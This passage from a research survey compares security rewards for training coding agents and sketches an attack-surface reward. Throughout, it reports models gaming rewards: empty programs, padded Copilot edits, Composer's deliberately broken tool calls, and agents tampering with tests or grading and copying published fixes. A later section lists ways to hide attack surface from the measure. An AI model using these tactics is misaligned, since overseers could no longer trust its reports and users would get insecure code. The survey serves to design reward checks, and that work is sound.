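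PatchBench suggests how thorough the security tests would have to be. If the only test were the original crash, almost all of Codex's patches would pass, and about 39% of the patches a size penalty chose among would be wrong. The full set of checks excludes those patches, but when Shen and colleagues reviewed the Codex patches that passed every check, they found that 7.1% still left part of the underlying mistake in place. They describe these patches as overly invasive, with changes to surrounding code that the tests didn't exercise. A size penalty might discourage such patches, but nobody has tried it.

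## How do existing security rewards work, and do they hold up in training?

Of the rewards researchers have tested, security rewards are the most similar to an attack surface reward. They combine a score for working code with a score for security, which can come from a static analyser, a trained vulnerability detector or an attack on the running program. Models reliably learn to raise these scores, but whether their code also becomes more secure depends largely on whether the security score comes from analysing the code or running it.

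The most useful independent check is Func-Sec@1, the share of single attempts that pass both functional and security tests. An empty program and a working program with a known vulnerability both fail it.

### Rewards from static analysis

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, describe a method called REAL, which averages two scores:

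reward = ½ × quality + ½ × share of unit tests passed

Quality is 1 if a static analyser finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. Code that doesn't run gets −1. The researchers built their own analyser, which follows user input through the program to sensitive operations such as database queries and gives a warning if nothing on the way makes the input safe. They designed it to catch as many flaws as possible, even if that made it somewhat less precise.

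In early experiments that rewarded only quality, the model wrote empty programs or programs containing only comments. The table shows a later comparison for a 7-billion-parameter model on 164 test tasks.

| Reward | Passes unit tests, % | No flaw found, % | Both, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 29.88 | 39.02 | 10.98 |
| Tests only | 78.05 | 34.76 | 28.66 |
| Analyser only | 34.15 | 83.54 | 28.66 |
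| Tests and analyser | 75.61 | 82.93 | 61.59 |

Training on tests alone made the code slightly less secure by the analyser's standard. On a second set of tasks, all involving database queries, the share of programs with no flaw found fell from 88.24% to 5.88%. Pasting user input straight into a query is an easy way to get the right answer, and code that does this can still pass ordinary tests.

The quality figures for the combined reward come from the same analyser that supplied the reward. The strong results therefore show that the model learned to satisfy the analyser, but not how many of the remaining programs an attacker could break.

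In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) took their security reward from CodeGuru, an Amazon code analyser. They also used CodeGuru in some evaluations, but two of their benchmarks measured security in other ways. Responses without code always counted as secure, and the model soon learned to exploit this, so they changed the reward to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code and 0 for vulnerable code. They kept a partial reward for refusals because they also wanted the model to refuse requests for malicious code. Separate tasks with unit tests helped preserve the model's programming ability.

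Reinforcement learning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's share of secure programs from 54.7% to 98.4% on CodeLMSec, a benchmark that judges security with the static analyser CodeQL. On the Python part of CWEval, which runs functional and security tests, the model scored 52.0% both before and after training. The gain carried over from one analyser to another but not to tests that run the code. The CWEval percentages imply only 25 tasks, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed, but one as large as the CodeLMSec gain would have shown.

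An older method, SafeCoder, shows the same gap more clearly. It fine-tunes a model on examples of secure code, without reinforcement learning. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, it scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec but only 20.0% on CWEval, where the untrained model scored 48.0%. They attribute much of its apparent security to refusing requests.

A reward can also fail because the analyser rarely finds anything. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gives function a weight of 0.6 and security a weight of 0.4, and scores security with Bandit, a Python analyser. The function score gives partial credit: 0.2 if the code parses, 0.4 if it runs, 0.6 if it prints something, and up to 1 as it passes more tests. This helps weak models, which would otherwise get 0 for nearly everything.

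In a pilot with 20 prompts per model, Bandit found no problem in any program, so the security term was the same for every attempt. Analysers find little to flag in broken code. More than half of the baseline model's outputs weren't valid Python, but all of them counted as clean. In a larger benchmark of existing models, the model that passed all the tests least often (on 1.3% of tasks) also had the highest clean rate (99.7%).

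### What static analysers miss

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* gives three reasons why static analysers make poor rewards. The analysers cover only a fixed list of flaws and languages. They are slow to run on the thousands of programs that training has to score at every step. Many also need code that compiles, but the answer to a training task is often a single function, which may not compile on its own.

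The last two problems are manageable. Liu and colleagues could analyse thousands of programs in less than a minute by combining many into one request, as if they belonged to a single project. A coding agent usually works in a complete project, so its code can often be compiled, although compiling a large project for every attempt takes time.

Coverage is the more serious problem, and adding rules only partly solves it. A rule can recognise a dangerous function call, but many vulnerabilities come from a missing check, such as one on the input or on who is making the request. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) tested static analysers on programs that 12 models wrote for 899 tasks with security tests. The analysers reported a relevant issue in only 15% of the programs that worked but were insecure, and in 12% of the secure ones.

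Suppose a reward gives 1 to a program with no warnings and 0 to any other. At these rates, secure programs would average 0.88 and insecure ones 0.85. Training could still raise the average reward by teaching the model to avoid whatever triggers warnings, but that would have little to do with security.

Rahman and colleagues also found a problem that even a perfect detector would not solve. For 86% of the insecure working programs, the other samples for the same task were all insecure too, so a security score gives GRPO no difference to learn from. Researchers can look for tasks where attempts differ in security, or first teach the model what secure code looks like. Liu and colleagues taught the model first, and their preliminary experiments without that stage were ineffective.

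### Learned detectors and the cost to functionality

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* presents SecCoderX, a method that replaces the analyser with a trained detector. The detector is an 8-billion-parameter language model that was fine-tuned on GPT-4.1's explanations of why pieces of code were or weren't vulnerable, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. During training of the code-writing model, the detector receives the type of flaw each task is likely to produce, so it has to check for only that weakness instead of searching for any.

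Across four collections of labelled code, the detector found 81.20% of the vulnerable samples, and 59.37% of its warnings were correct. It did slightly better overall than GPT-4.1, but it is a noisy basis for a reward because about four in ten of its warnings were false.

SecCoderX doesn't run unit tests during training, because writing them for 24,000 generated tasks would cost too much. It instead compares each program with the one the model wrote for the same task before training:

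reward = *F* + *V* + *L* + *V* × *L* × (1 + *S*)

- *F* is 1 if the answer is formatted as a code block.
- *V* is 2 if the detector considers the code secure, and 0 otherwise.
- *L* is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 outside those limits.
- *S* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the structure of the two programs is.

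The length limits are deliberately uneven because most security fixes add code. The examples below assume correct formatting and, for every program except the empty one, a similarity of 0.8.

| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Judged secure, about the original length | 7.6 |
| Judged insecure, about the original length | 2.0 |
| Judged secure, 40% shorter | 0.7 |
| Judged insecure, 60% longer | −1.0 |
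| Empty | −3.0 |
| Judged secure, 60% longer | −6.2 |

The formula deals with empty programs, but it can penalize code for being secure. If a ten-line function needs six more lines to be safe, the safe version scores lower than an insecure version of the same length, and lower than an empty answer. This happens because the negative length score multiplies the security score, so a higher security score makes the penalty larger. Anyone who adds a size limit to a security reward should check for this kind of reversal.

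The researchers designed these terms to avoid what they call the functionality-security paradox, in which training for security makes a model worse at writing working code. They measure this trade-off with the effective safety rate, which counts a secure program in proportion to how well it works and an insecure program as zero. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average rate of 32.45% across two benchmarks. SafeCoder lowered it to 20.15%, and ProSec, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered it to 20.53%. SecCoderX raised it to 35.82%. The SecCoderX model also did slightly better than the original on two general programming benchmarks when given one attempt, while the models trained with the two older methods did worse.

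This is reasonable evidence that the conflict isn't inevitable, though the gains were uneven. Each pair in the table gives the effective safety rate before and after SecCoderX training.

| Model | CyberSecEval, % | CWEval, % |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 20.96 / 25.81 | 18.96 / 18.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 26.49 / 29.50 | 30.39 / 34.31 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 31.98 / 37.32 | 32.91 / 34.31 |

CyberSecEval normally detects insecure code by matching patterns, and the researchers had a language model judge whether the CyberSecEval programs worked. CWEval runs tests. Two of the three models improved more on CyberSecEval than on CWEval, and CodeLlama got slightly worse on CWEval.

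Removing the length term from the reward lowered the share of secure programs by 5.73 percentage points, almost as much as removing the detector, which lowered it by 5.95. The researchers suggest that the length limit keeps the model looking for local repairs to its original answer instead of switching to unrelated designs. Removing the structural term, which rewards similarity to the original code, lowered functionality by 5.55 points but raised security by 1.97, and the effective safety rate rose slightly. The structural term therefore protected functionality but seems to have prevented some security fixes.

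### Rewards for individual tokens

The rewards so far give one number to a whole program, even when its security depends on a single line. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, instead give credit to individual tokens. In their method, SRCode, a stronger "teacher" model reads each program and marks the tokens that implement a protection. The reward for a token is

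reward = *R* + *α* (if the teacher marked the token) + *G* / *n* (if the program has a vulnerability)

*R* is the score from an ordinary reward model, and *α* is a fixed bonus. *G* is a negative number that depends on how many vulnerabilities the teacher finds and how severe they are, and *n* is the number of tokens in the program. The penalty is therefore spread evenly over the program, while the bonus goes only to the protective code.

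On CWEval's C and C++ tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model had a Func-Sec@1 of 28.9% before training and 32.7% after fine-tuning on examples of finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Adding reinforcement learning lowered the score to 30.8% with an ordinary reward but raised it to 38.5% with the token rewards. The difference between the two rewards is about four of the 52 tasks. The token rewards also led to higher scores on two other security benchmarks.

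One possible weakness of the formula is that the bonuses add up, so a program with many marked tokens and one vulnerability can receive a higher total than a short program with no vulnerability, depending on the sizes of *α* and *G*. The experiments don't address this. The reward also can't penalize a missing check, since there is no token to attach the penalty to. And it relies entirely on the teacher's judgment, which Quan and colleagues acknowledge limits the quality of training.

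### Rewards from executed attacks

A reward can avoid guessing whether code is vulnerable by attacking it. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, built a system called FALCON that works in three steps:

1. **Attack.** A language model writes short scripts, called probes, that call the changed code with hostile input. It isn't allowed to state what the correct result would be.
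2. **Filter.** FALCON rejects probes that fake a result, for instance by replacing the function under attack or by performing the dangerous operation themselves. In tests on repository tasks, it rejected 11.39% of 24,515 probes.
3. **Judge.** FALCON runs the remaining probes in a sandbox and records what happens. It looks first for crashes, then applies 21 fixed rules, and asks a language model only about cases that are still unclear.

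For the report download service described earlier, a probe could put a file containing a marker outside the reports folder and request it under an encoded name. If the marker appears in the response, the judge can tell that the service is insecure without understanding the code.

This makes judging much easier. Le and colleagues compared several ways of judging attacks from CWEval whose outcomes were already known. GPT-5.2 was right 61.16% of the time when it read the source code and 87.99% when it read the execution record. FALCON's crash check and fixed rules, which use no language model, were right 97.54% of the time. CodeQL, which analyzed only the code, was right 56.68% of the time.

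These figures don't measure how well FALCON finds attacks. With 5 to 10 probes requested per target, GPT-5.4 as the attacker broke its own code on 36.13% of CWEval's tasks, compared with 20.17% with a single probe. A small budget therefore misses many flaws, and a program that survives may still be vulnerable to attacks that weren't tried.

Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, also set the reward by building and running code, but they wanted to train better code reviewers. They trained two groups of models against each other, with one writing patches that can hide a vulnerability and the other reviewing those patches.

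### Four kinds of feedback over five rounds

Le and colleagues first tested the signals without changing any model's weights. GPT-5.4 mini wrote a solution to each of CWEval's 119 tasks, then revised its code over five rounds using feedback from one signal. They recorded how many programs each signal rated as secure and used CWEval's own tests, which were hidden from the signals, as an independent check.

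| Feedback | Gain in the signal's own score, points | Gain in held-out Func-Sec@1, points |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the source code | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Tests written by the attacking model | 11.8 | −1.7 |
| CodeQL | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| FALCON | 33.3 | 25.2 |

The language model judge's feedback produced zero improvement overall, although the middle column alone makes it look about three times as effective as CodeQL. The feedback evidently helped in some languages and hurt in others. The share of successful programs rose from 64% to 88% in Python, but fell from 66.67% to 47.62% in C++ and from 42.11% to 31.58% in Go. The judge's own score did not reflect this difference.

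Tests written by the attacking model failed for a different reason. The model had to predict the correct output for each hostile input, and a wrong prediction makes sound code look faulty. FALCON's attacker was the same model, but it only had to supply the input. This suggests that the model had more trouble predicting correct outputs than thinking of attacks.

CodeQL is an exception. Its gains were small, but its own score didn't overstate them. A narrow signal can be accurate about the few things it detects, at least over five rounds of repair.

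FALCON raised held-out Func-Sec@1 from 61.34% to 86.55%, though about a quarter of the gain in its own score still didn't carry over. The benefit was much smaller on repository tasks, which are closer to what coding agents do. When Le and colleagues added FALCON to three agent programs working on 186 Python tasks, the share of tasks that met the benchmark's security standard rose by an average of 3.2 to 5.0 percentage points across the programs, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4, it rose from 20.25% to 25.27%. The reference patches for these tasks average 172.1 lines, compared with 10.0 on CWEval, so there is far more code in which to miss a flaw.

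### Six rewards in training

Repair over five rounds puts little pressure on a signal. Training puts much more. Le and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on the same collection of tasks for which REAL was developed. Every reward gave half its weight to unit tests and half to security:

reward = 0.5 × share of unit tests passed + 0.5 × security score

The versions differed only in their security score, which came from REAL's analyser, SecCodePRM (a model trained to score code for security), FALCON, or the average of two of these. The researchers trained each version three times with different random seeds and tested it on 164 held-out tasks, using functional and security tests that were not part of any reward.

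| Source of the security score | 3B, held-out Func-Sec@1, % | 7B, held-out Func-Sec@1, % |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.75 | 57.13 |
| SecCodePRM | 29.46 | 54.50 |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.01 | 56.89 |
| FALCON | 49.27 | 68.70 |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.25 | 70.87 |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 51.95 | 77.26 |

Training reward rose in all six versions. With REAL or SecCodePRM alone, the 3-billion-parameter model's reward kept rising after its held-out score had begun to fall. Using the reward to decide when to stop training would therefore have produced a worse model than an earlier checkpoint.

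Averaging REAL with SecCodePRM didn't help, although they work in quite different ways. Averaging either of them with FALCON gave better results than FALCON alone, plausibly because FALCON's errors and theirs complement each other. To avoid penalising sound code, FALCON's training reward withholds the security score only when a fixed rule or a crash demonstrates a violation, so a program that no probe managed to test counts as secure. REAL's analyser and SecCodePRM examine every program, so they can penalise flaws that no probe reached, while FALCON supplies evidence that they lack.

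FALCON could probably do better than these results. Writing new probes at every training step would have been expensive, so the attacker wrote one set per task in advance, based on the untrained model's solutions. A model could learn to resist only those probes, but the held-out scores suggest that this one mostly learned something more general.

REAL's published results look considerably better than those in the table. Yao and colleagues reported that 60.37% of programs from their 3-billion-parameter model and 61.59% from their 7-billion-parameter model passed both the unit tests and the analyser. The corresponding figures in the table, which use security tests, are 38.75% and 57.13%. The training algorithms differ, so the gap isn't purely due to the evaluation method, but one would expect higher scores when the same checks are used for both reward and evaluation.

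The earlier study also appears to contradict the new one. When Yao and colleagues replaced their analyser with the tasks' security tests during training, the 7-billion-parameter model's combined score fell from 61.59% to 31.71%. Training with the analyser had an advantage, since the analyser also scored the results. But the model trained with security tests also passed fewer ordinary unit tests (63.41% against 75.61%), which the choice of security evaluator can't explain. A few fixed security tests may be a poor training signal. FALCON's success therefore doesn't show that every reward based on execution beats every static one.

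The held-out security tests are themselves executed attacks, so they may favour a reward that also runs attacks over one that finds flaws no test reaches. None of the six versions was trained on unit tests alone, so the comparison ranks the security scores against each other but doesn't show how much any of them added to ordinary training.

### Attack surface scores as a reward

An attack surface score is more like REAL's analyser than FALCON, because a tool calculates it from the code without demonstrating an attack. The repair and training experiments give good reason to expect that an agent could greatly lower such a score without making its code more secure. They also suggest that adding a second score computed from code would not fix this, and that a surface score might work better alongside executed attacks than as the only measure of security. This is an extrapolation, since nobody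 has tried the combination.

Surface scores have one advantage over vulnerability detectors. A new endpoint or open port is present in the program, so a tool can often find the line responsible. A token-level reward like SRCode's could then penalise only that line. Missing protections are still a problem for surface scores, but a smaller one than for vulnerability detectors. A tool that understands the web framework can usually tell whether an endpoint requires a login, but it can't easily tell whether a function checks its input properly.

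Static analysers and endpoint counts also err in different ways. When a static analyser gives a false warning, it is wrong about the code. An endpoint count can be correct and still not separate a safe program from an unsafe one, as with the document importer described earlier, so a more accurate tool would not help.

Executed attacks can't replace an attack-surface score. If an agent adds an endpoint that nobody requested and the endpoint survives the probes, FALCON classifies the program as secure, even though the endpoint gives future attackers another place to look for vulnerabilities.

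FALCON may discourage such additions indirectly. When it checks a patch, it attacks each changed function, and if any attack succeeds, it labels the whole patch insecure. If each function had an independent 5% chance of failing, a patch that changed two functions would pass about 90% of the time, and one that changed ten would pass about 60% of the time. An agent trained on these verdicts would have some reason to change fewer functions. This pressure was probably weak or absent in the training experiment, because the fixed probes targeted what the untrained model had written and would not have tested any new endpoints the agent added after training began.

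## How would an attack surface reward be built, and how could an agent game it?

Nobody appears to have trained or scored coding agents on the attack surface of the software they write. Some researchers have come close by training agents to use fewer privileges, shrinking programs automatically, or scoring security fixes on several measures at once.

### The closest attempts

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learns to complete tasks with as little authority as possible. Its reward is

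reward = 0.60*S* + 0.20*E* − 0.20*P* − 0.05*U* + 0.10*H* − 0.75*B* − 0.05*F*ᵤ − 0.12*F*ᵣ

*S* and *E* represent success at the task. *P* measures privilege beyond what the task needs, and *U* penalises long or repetitive runs. *H* rewards the agent for escalating correctly. *B* is the severity of any actions the system blocked, and the last two terms cover malformed actions and forbidden reads.

Some extra rewards have a mathematical form that guarantees they won't change which behaviour is best. The researchers deliberately chose privilege terms without that guarantee, because they want the model to prefer a different solution, not just learn the same one faster. A surface penalty would also need to be able to change which solution is best.

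*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes a similar approach, using GRPO to teach agents to retry a low-privilege tool before turning to a more powerful one. Both papers concern what an agent does while it works, but an agent could use very few privileges and still write a program with an open administration page.

Debloating tools are closer to the goal because they change the program itself. In *Improving Program Debloating with 1-DU Chain Minimality*, Kim, Pande and Orso (2024) used reinforcement learning to choose which code to delete from ten command-line programs, subject to tests. They compared their tool, RLDebloatDU, with Chisel and the more cautious Razor.

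| Tool | Average reduction in gadgets | Known vulnerabilities left, out of 10 originally |
|---|---|---|
| Chisel | 65.26% | 7 |
| RLDebloatDU | 63.39% | 4 |
| Razor | 36.7% | 6 |

Chisel removed the most gadgets and left the most vulnerabilities, apparently because it deleted code that had fixed old flaws. The numbers are small, but they show that ranking tools by attack surface can give a different order from ranking them by the vulnerabilities they leave, which is the outcome that matters. *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023) used two measures of how useful the remaining gadgets would be to an attacker, and found that the tools it tested had no significant effect on either.

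The nearest existing reward for patches comes from DeepSource, a company that sells code analysis tools. Its prototype asks agents to fix a real vulnerability in a Go library and adds up five scores:

| Score | Weight |
|---|---|
| A checker for this vulnerability no longer gives a warning | 0.40 |
| The patch introduces no new issues | 0.25 |
| Regression tests pass | 0.20 |
| Overall code quality | 0.10 |
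| The patch is small | 0.05 |

DeepSource ran ten existing models on the task, with 29 attempts in total, but had not yet trained a model with the reward. Every attempt stopped the checker's warnings, but in two of GPT-5.3-Codex's three attempts, the regression tests showed that the vulnerability was still there. Those two attempts still scored about 0.80, compared with 0.997 for its working fix. A score of 0.80 is arguably too high for a fix that leaves the vulnerability open.

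### A candidate reward

The following formula avoids that problem by giving no reward to a patch that fails any test. It is an untested illustration with invented numbers.

reward = 0 if any functional or security test fails

reward = 1 − min(0.05 × *E*, 0.3) if every test passes

*E* is the excess surface, the surface a patch adds beyond what the task needs. The cap of 0.3 means a passing patch always earns at least 0.7. An agent earns nothing for returning the code unchanged, as long as at least one test fails on the original code.

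Suppose the task is to let users of the notes application download their notes as a PDF. As before, an endpoint with ordinary privileges contributes 1 if it requires a login and 3 if it is open to everyone. Each new package or permission contributes 1. The task needs one endpoint behind the login and one package for creating PDFs, so the needed surface is 2. An agent produces three patches:

- **Patch A** adds only the endpoint and the package.
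- **Patch B** adds both, along with a public preview page and permission to delete stored files. Nobody asked for either.
- **Patch C** adds the package and a PDF option on the existing page for viewing notes. The new option doesn't check who owns a note, so any user can download another user's notes.

| Patch | Surface added | Excess | Tests | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | All pass | 1.0 |
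| B | 6 | 4 | All pass | 0.8 |
| C | 1 | 0 | A security test fails | 0 |

A reward for a small attack surface alone would favour patch C, the only one with a vulnerability. Functional tests alone would give all three patches the same reward. The formula ranks them correctly, but only because somebody wrote a security test that logs in as one user and requests another user's note.

If these three patches formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be about +0.93, +0.46 and −1.39, so training would still make patch B more likely, but half as strongly as patch A. In a group with only A and B, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so training would make B less likely. As with size penalties, the agent would learn about excess surface mainly from tasks it could already solve.

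### Counting additions

The reward could use the program's total surface, the net change or only the additions. All attempts at a task start from the same code, so without a cap, using the total would have the same effect as using the net change. With the cap, using the total would give the maximum penalty to every attempt on a program that already had a surface of 40, and the agent would learn nothing about surface.

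An agent can also game the net change by deleting something else to offset an addition. If patch B also removed the public search page, which contributes 3, its excess would fall from 4 to 1. The unrequested preview page and the permission to delete files would still be there, and users would have lost their search. Counting only additions removes this incentive. It also gives an agent no credit for removing old endpoints, which seems acceptable unless the task asks for that cleanup.

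### Deciding what the task needs

The needed surface is the hardest part of the formula to measure. One option is to use the surface that the project's developers added when they did the same task. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) has a rubric that could help compare the agent's edits with the developers'. The rubric labels an agent's edit as extra only if the developers made no corresponding edit and the requested functions don't depend on it. A helper function that the requested code calls is not extra, even if the developers didn't write one.

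The developers' patch is only one possible solution, though. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 patches that had passed their tests, all from the training data of the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B. Of these, 169 behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one case that the task described. A language model reviewed the 169 and judged 91 of the differences harmless, including 15 where the agent had followed the instructions more closely than the reference did. A reward that treated every departure from the developers' patch as excess would often be wrong.

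A written specification of the endpoints, permissions and packages that a task allows can be more accurate, but somebody would have to write one for each of thousands of tasks. A language model could draft them from a rubric like the one in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026). Under that rubric, a change to dependencies or configuration is acceptable if the fix requires it, the change is minimal and the agent discloses it. Unrequested upgrades count as overeager.

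Removal tests need neither a reference nor a specification. A tool would remove each new endpoint, permission or package in turn and rerun the tests, much as Goel and colleagues did with blocks of code. A patch with six additions would need six more test runs, which takes a lot of compute when training scores thousands of attempts. The tests also have to cover everything the user asked for. If no test covers logging out, a logout page that the user requested will look unnecessary.

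The safest rule would be to count an addition as excess only if neither the specification nor the developers' patch includes it and the tests still pass without it. This would miss some excess surface but would rarely penalise necessary work. That seems the right balance for a reward, because an agent learns from systematic mistaken penalties just as it does from correct ones.

### Weights, caps and limits

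During training, the reward's weights influence which choices the agent avoids. If the penalty for adding packages is too large, an agent may write its own risky replacements, so the reward should follow the benchmark design by Singla and colleagues and penalize a package only when the project or the standard library already does the job. Permissions are simpler to handle because a tool such as PrivLess can identify the ones the code doesn't use.

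If a single cap covered endpoints, permissions and packages, packages alone could also use it up. In the study by Vangala and Malik, JavaScript projects installed about 11 packages for each one the agent declared. If every installed package added 1 to the penalty, a single unnecessary dependency could reach the cap, and adding an open endpoint to the same patch would not increase the penalty. Separate caps for the three categories would prevent this.

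A hard limit would give zero reward to any patch whose excess passed a threshold. This suits additions that nobody would accept, such as an administration page without a login. For milder additions, a limit would discard working patches only slightly over the threshold and give the agent no reason to improve on patches already under it. A sensible reward would combine a few hard limits with a small penalty for all other additions.

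The penalty could also ignore very small differences. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by teams at Microsoft, describes training a model that suggests edits as a developer types, and compares twelve versions of it. Versions penalised only for serious formatting errors generally completed code better than those also penalised for edits that were correct but inefficiently expressed. The versions differed in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

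A small experiment by two Stanford students gives a reason for caution about scoring the attack surface after every edit instead of waiting for the final patch. In *Reward Density and Process-Reward Hacking in a Code-Repair MDP*, Wheeler and Lofwall trained a very small network to choose the next step for a language model that was repairing code. When they rewarded intermediate steps, the system solved none of the held-out problems in any of five training runs. It spent 31% of its actions running tests, compared with 8% under a simpler reward, and seldom chose to finish. An agent rewarded for each reduction in attack surface could similarly learn to add endpoints and then remove them.

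### Hiding surface from the measure

An agent can game the reward without intending to, because training makes any behaviour that scored well more likely, even if it did not reduce the attack surface. The methods below follow from the formula, but nobody has observed them under an attack surface reward. The text names any source that reports something similar under another reward.

**Merging endpoints.** Suppose a feature needs three pages behind a login, which together add 3 to the score. An agent could write one general page that takes the name of an operation and runs the matching code. This page would add only 1, but an outsider could still do the same three things. It might also need the combined privileges of all three operations. To prevent this, a tool should count the operations an outsider can trigger, for example by tracing which functions run in response to different requests.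 Banning general endpoints would be too strict, because some well-designed services use them.

An agent can avoid declaring a package by pasting its code into the project. The same code still runs, but scanners no longer recognise it, and the project stops receiving the package's security updates. A tool could compare new files with published packages, and the reward could penalise a copy at least as much as a declaration. A rewritten copy would be harder to detect, which is another reason to keep the weight for packages low.

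An agent could game the reward by moving behaviour into configuration. Its patch could read a list of pages to open from a settings file, or take a command to run from an environment variable. An analyser that checks only the code may find nothing new. The measurement should therefore include running the program with the settings the patch supplies. It should also count any new setting that can open a port or run a command, even if it is off by default.

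An agent could defeat a static analyser by generating endpoints at startup in a way the analyser can't follow. If the analysis fails and the training system discards the attempt, the agent avoids a penalty. Cursor reports a similar problem from training its coding model, Composer. It originally discarded attempts that contained an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those attempts as negative examples. An attack surface reward should likewise be zero for any patch the analyser can't measure.

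### Removing protections and features

An agent could game the reward by removing security checks. Some measures count every input a program relies on, including certificates and HTTP headers, so removing a check that reads a signature from a header lowers the score. Rewards based only on tests have already failed to penalize such changes. One patch that Rajan examined removed the HTTPS and signature-method checks from an OAuth endpoint, which issues access tokens to other programs, and still passed the tests.

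The obvious remedy is more security tests, but language models don't write them reliably. When Rajan had a model write tests to block known wrong patches, the correct patch also failed 61.9% of them. It works better to keep a new test only if the reference fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it. With this filter, Rajan obtained a valid test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the same agent's training data. The filter requires an example of the wrong patch, so it can only close loopholes that someone has already found.

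**Deleting untested features.** If the reward counts only additions to the attack surface, an agent isn't rewarded for deleting old features, but it can still leave out part of a new one. One patch in Rajan's sample loaded only 400 of the 589 required lexers (components that break source code into tokens) and still passed the tests. A tool could list every entry point before and after a patch and reject any removal that the task didn't request. Only better tests or a detailed specification would help catch missing parts of new features.

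**Spreading changes over several patches.** If each patch may have an excess of 2 without penalty, an agent could add an excess of 6 over three patches. It could also add an unnecessary permission in one patch and code that uses it in the next, so that the permission looks necessary. Comparing the final version with the original program would reveal the total excess. It would reveal the unnecessary permission only if the tool also checked whether the task needed the code that uses it.

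Cursor found that when part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. This would earn nothing under the candidate formula, since a patch has to pass the tests. But a deployed agent often works through a long conversation, and a reward for such work would have to cover the whole conversation.

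### A bonus that produced empty edits

GitHub Copilot provides the clearest example of an agent gaming a count of its own edits. Teams at Microsoft wanted suggestions to include more follow-up edits, so they added a bonus to the reward. In one version, a suggestion gained 0.1 for two edits and 0.2 for three or more, but lost 0.1 for a single edit. Only suggestions that a language model judge scored at 0.7 or higher could earn the bonus.

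The teams compared nine models trained with variations of the bonus and nine trained without it. The table gives each group's median on a benchmark of recorded editing sessions.

| Measure | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Edits per suggestion | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| Acceptance rate | 34.4% | 30.7% |
| Rejection rate | 23.0% | 21.6% |
| Invalid edits | 0.56% | 0.73% |

The number of edits rose only slightly, and most measures of quality got worse. The models had learned to add meaningless edits, such as trivial comments. The rejection rate improved a little. The two groups differed in more than the bonus, so the report makes no statistical claims. Based on these results, the teams still removed the bonus and left such judgments to the language model judge.

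The judge's threshold of 0.7 was meant to limit the bonus to good suggestions, much as the candidate reward uses tests to guard the penalty. The models still padded their suggestions with extra comments. Under a surface penalty, an agent would probably leave out code instead, but it could exploit the test gate in a similar way. Once a patch passes the tests, the agent could still raise its reward through changes that the tests don't detect.

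### How often agents take shortcuts in training

Agents also get high rewards by finding the answer instead of working it out. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training coding agents and reports how often the agents took shortcuts before defences were added. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team gives similar figures for one of its models, after the team had already hidden later commits and restricted network access.

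| Behaviour | LEGO-RL, % | Qwen Team, % |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the project's history | 4.6 to 20.5 | 21.11 |
| Downloads or looks up a published fix | 1.9 | 4.32 and 7.03 |
| Edits or tampers with tests | 2.4 to 19.4 | 3.69 |
| Tampers with the grading system | – | 8.25 |
| Tailors the patch to visible tests | – | 30.00 |

The categories don't match exactly, so the columns are only roughly comparable. The Qwen Team counted retrieving a solution (4.32%) separately from looking up a fix elsewhere (7.03%).

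The Qwen Team's model solved 59.99% of tasks overall, 41.47% of those in which it tampered with the grading system, and 72.34% of those in which it retrieved a solution. Hiding the project's later history seems to have stopped most shortcuts from helping, while leaving the agent a reason to look for published answers.

Leaked answers would be especially useful to an agent if the surface reward used the developers' patch as its standard. A copy of that patch would pass the tests and have no excess surface, so the agent would earn the maximum reward without learning to limit the attack surface of its own code.

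Researchers have found fairly simple defences against leaks. Du, Jiang and colleagues reduce the project's history to a single commit while the agent works, block its internet access with a firewall, and withhold the tests until grading. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes disabling Git commands after agents used them to find the reference fix. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models also recovered missing code from build folders and other copies of the project, so its researchers deleted those as well.

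Such lists are never certain to be complete. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a more systematic method, in which a separate "hack agent" looks for exploits in the training tasks. The researchers fixed the exploits it found and ran it again until it could no longer exploit any task. The same method could test an attack surface reward before training. The hack agent would try to lower a program's surface score without reducing what an outsider can do, and each success would reveal a fault in the measure.

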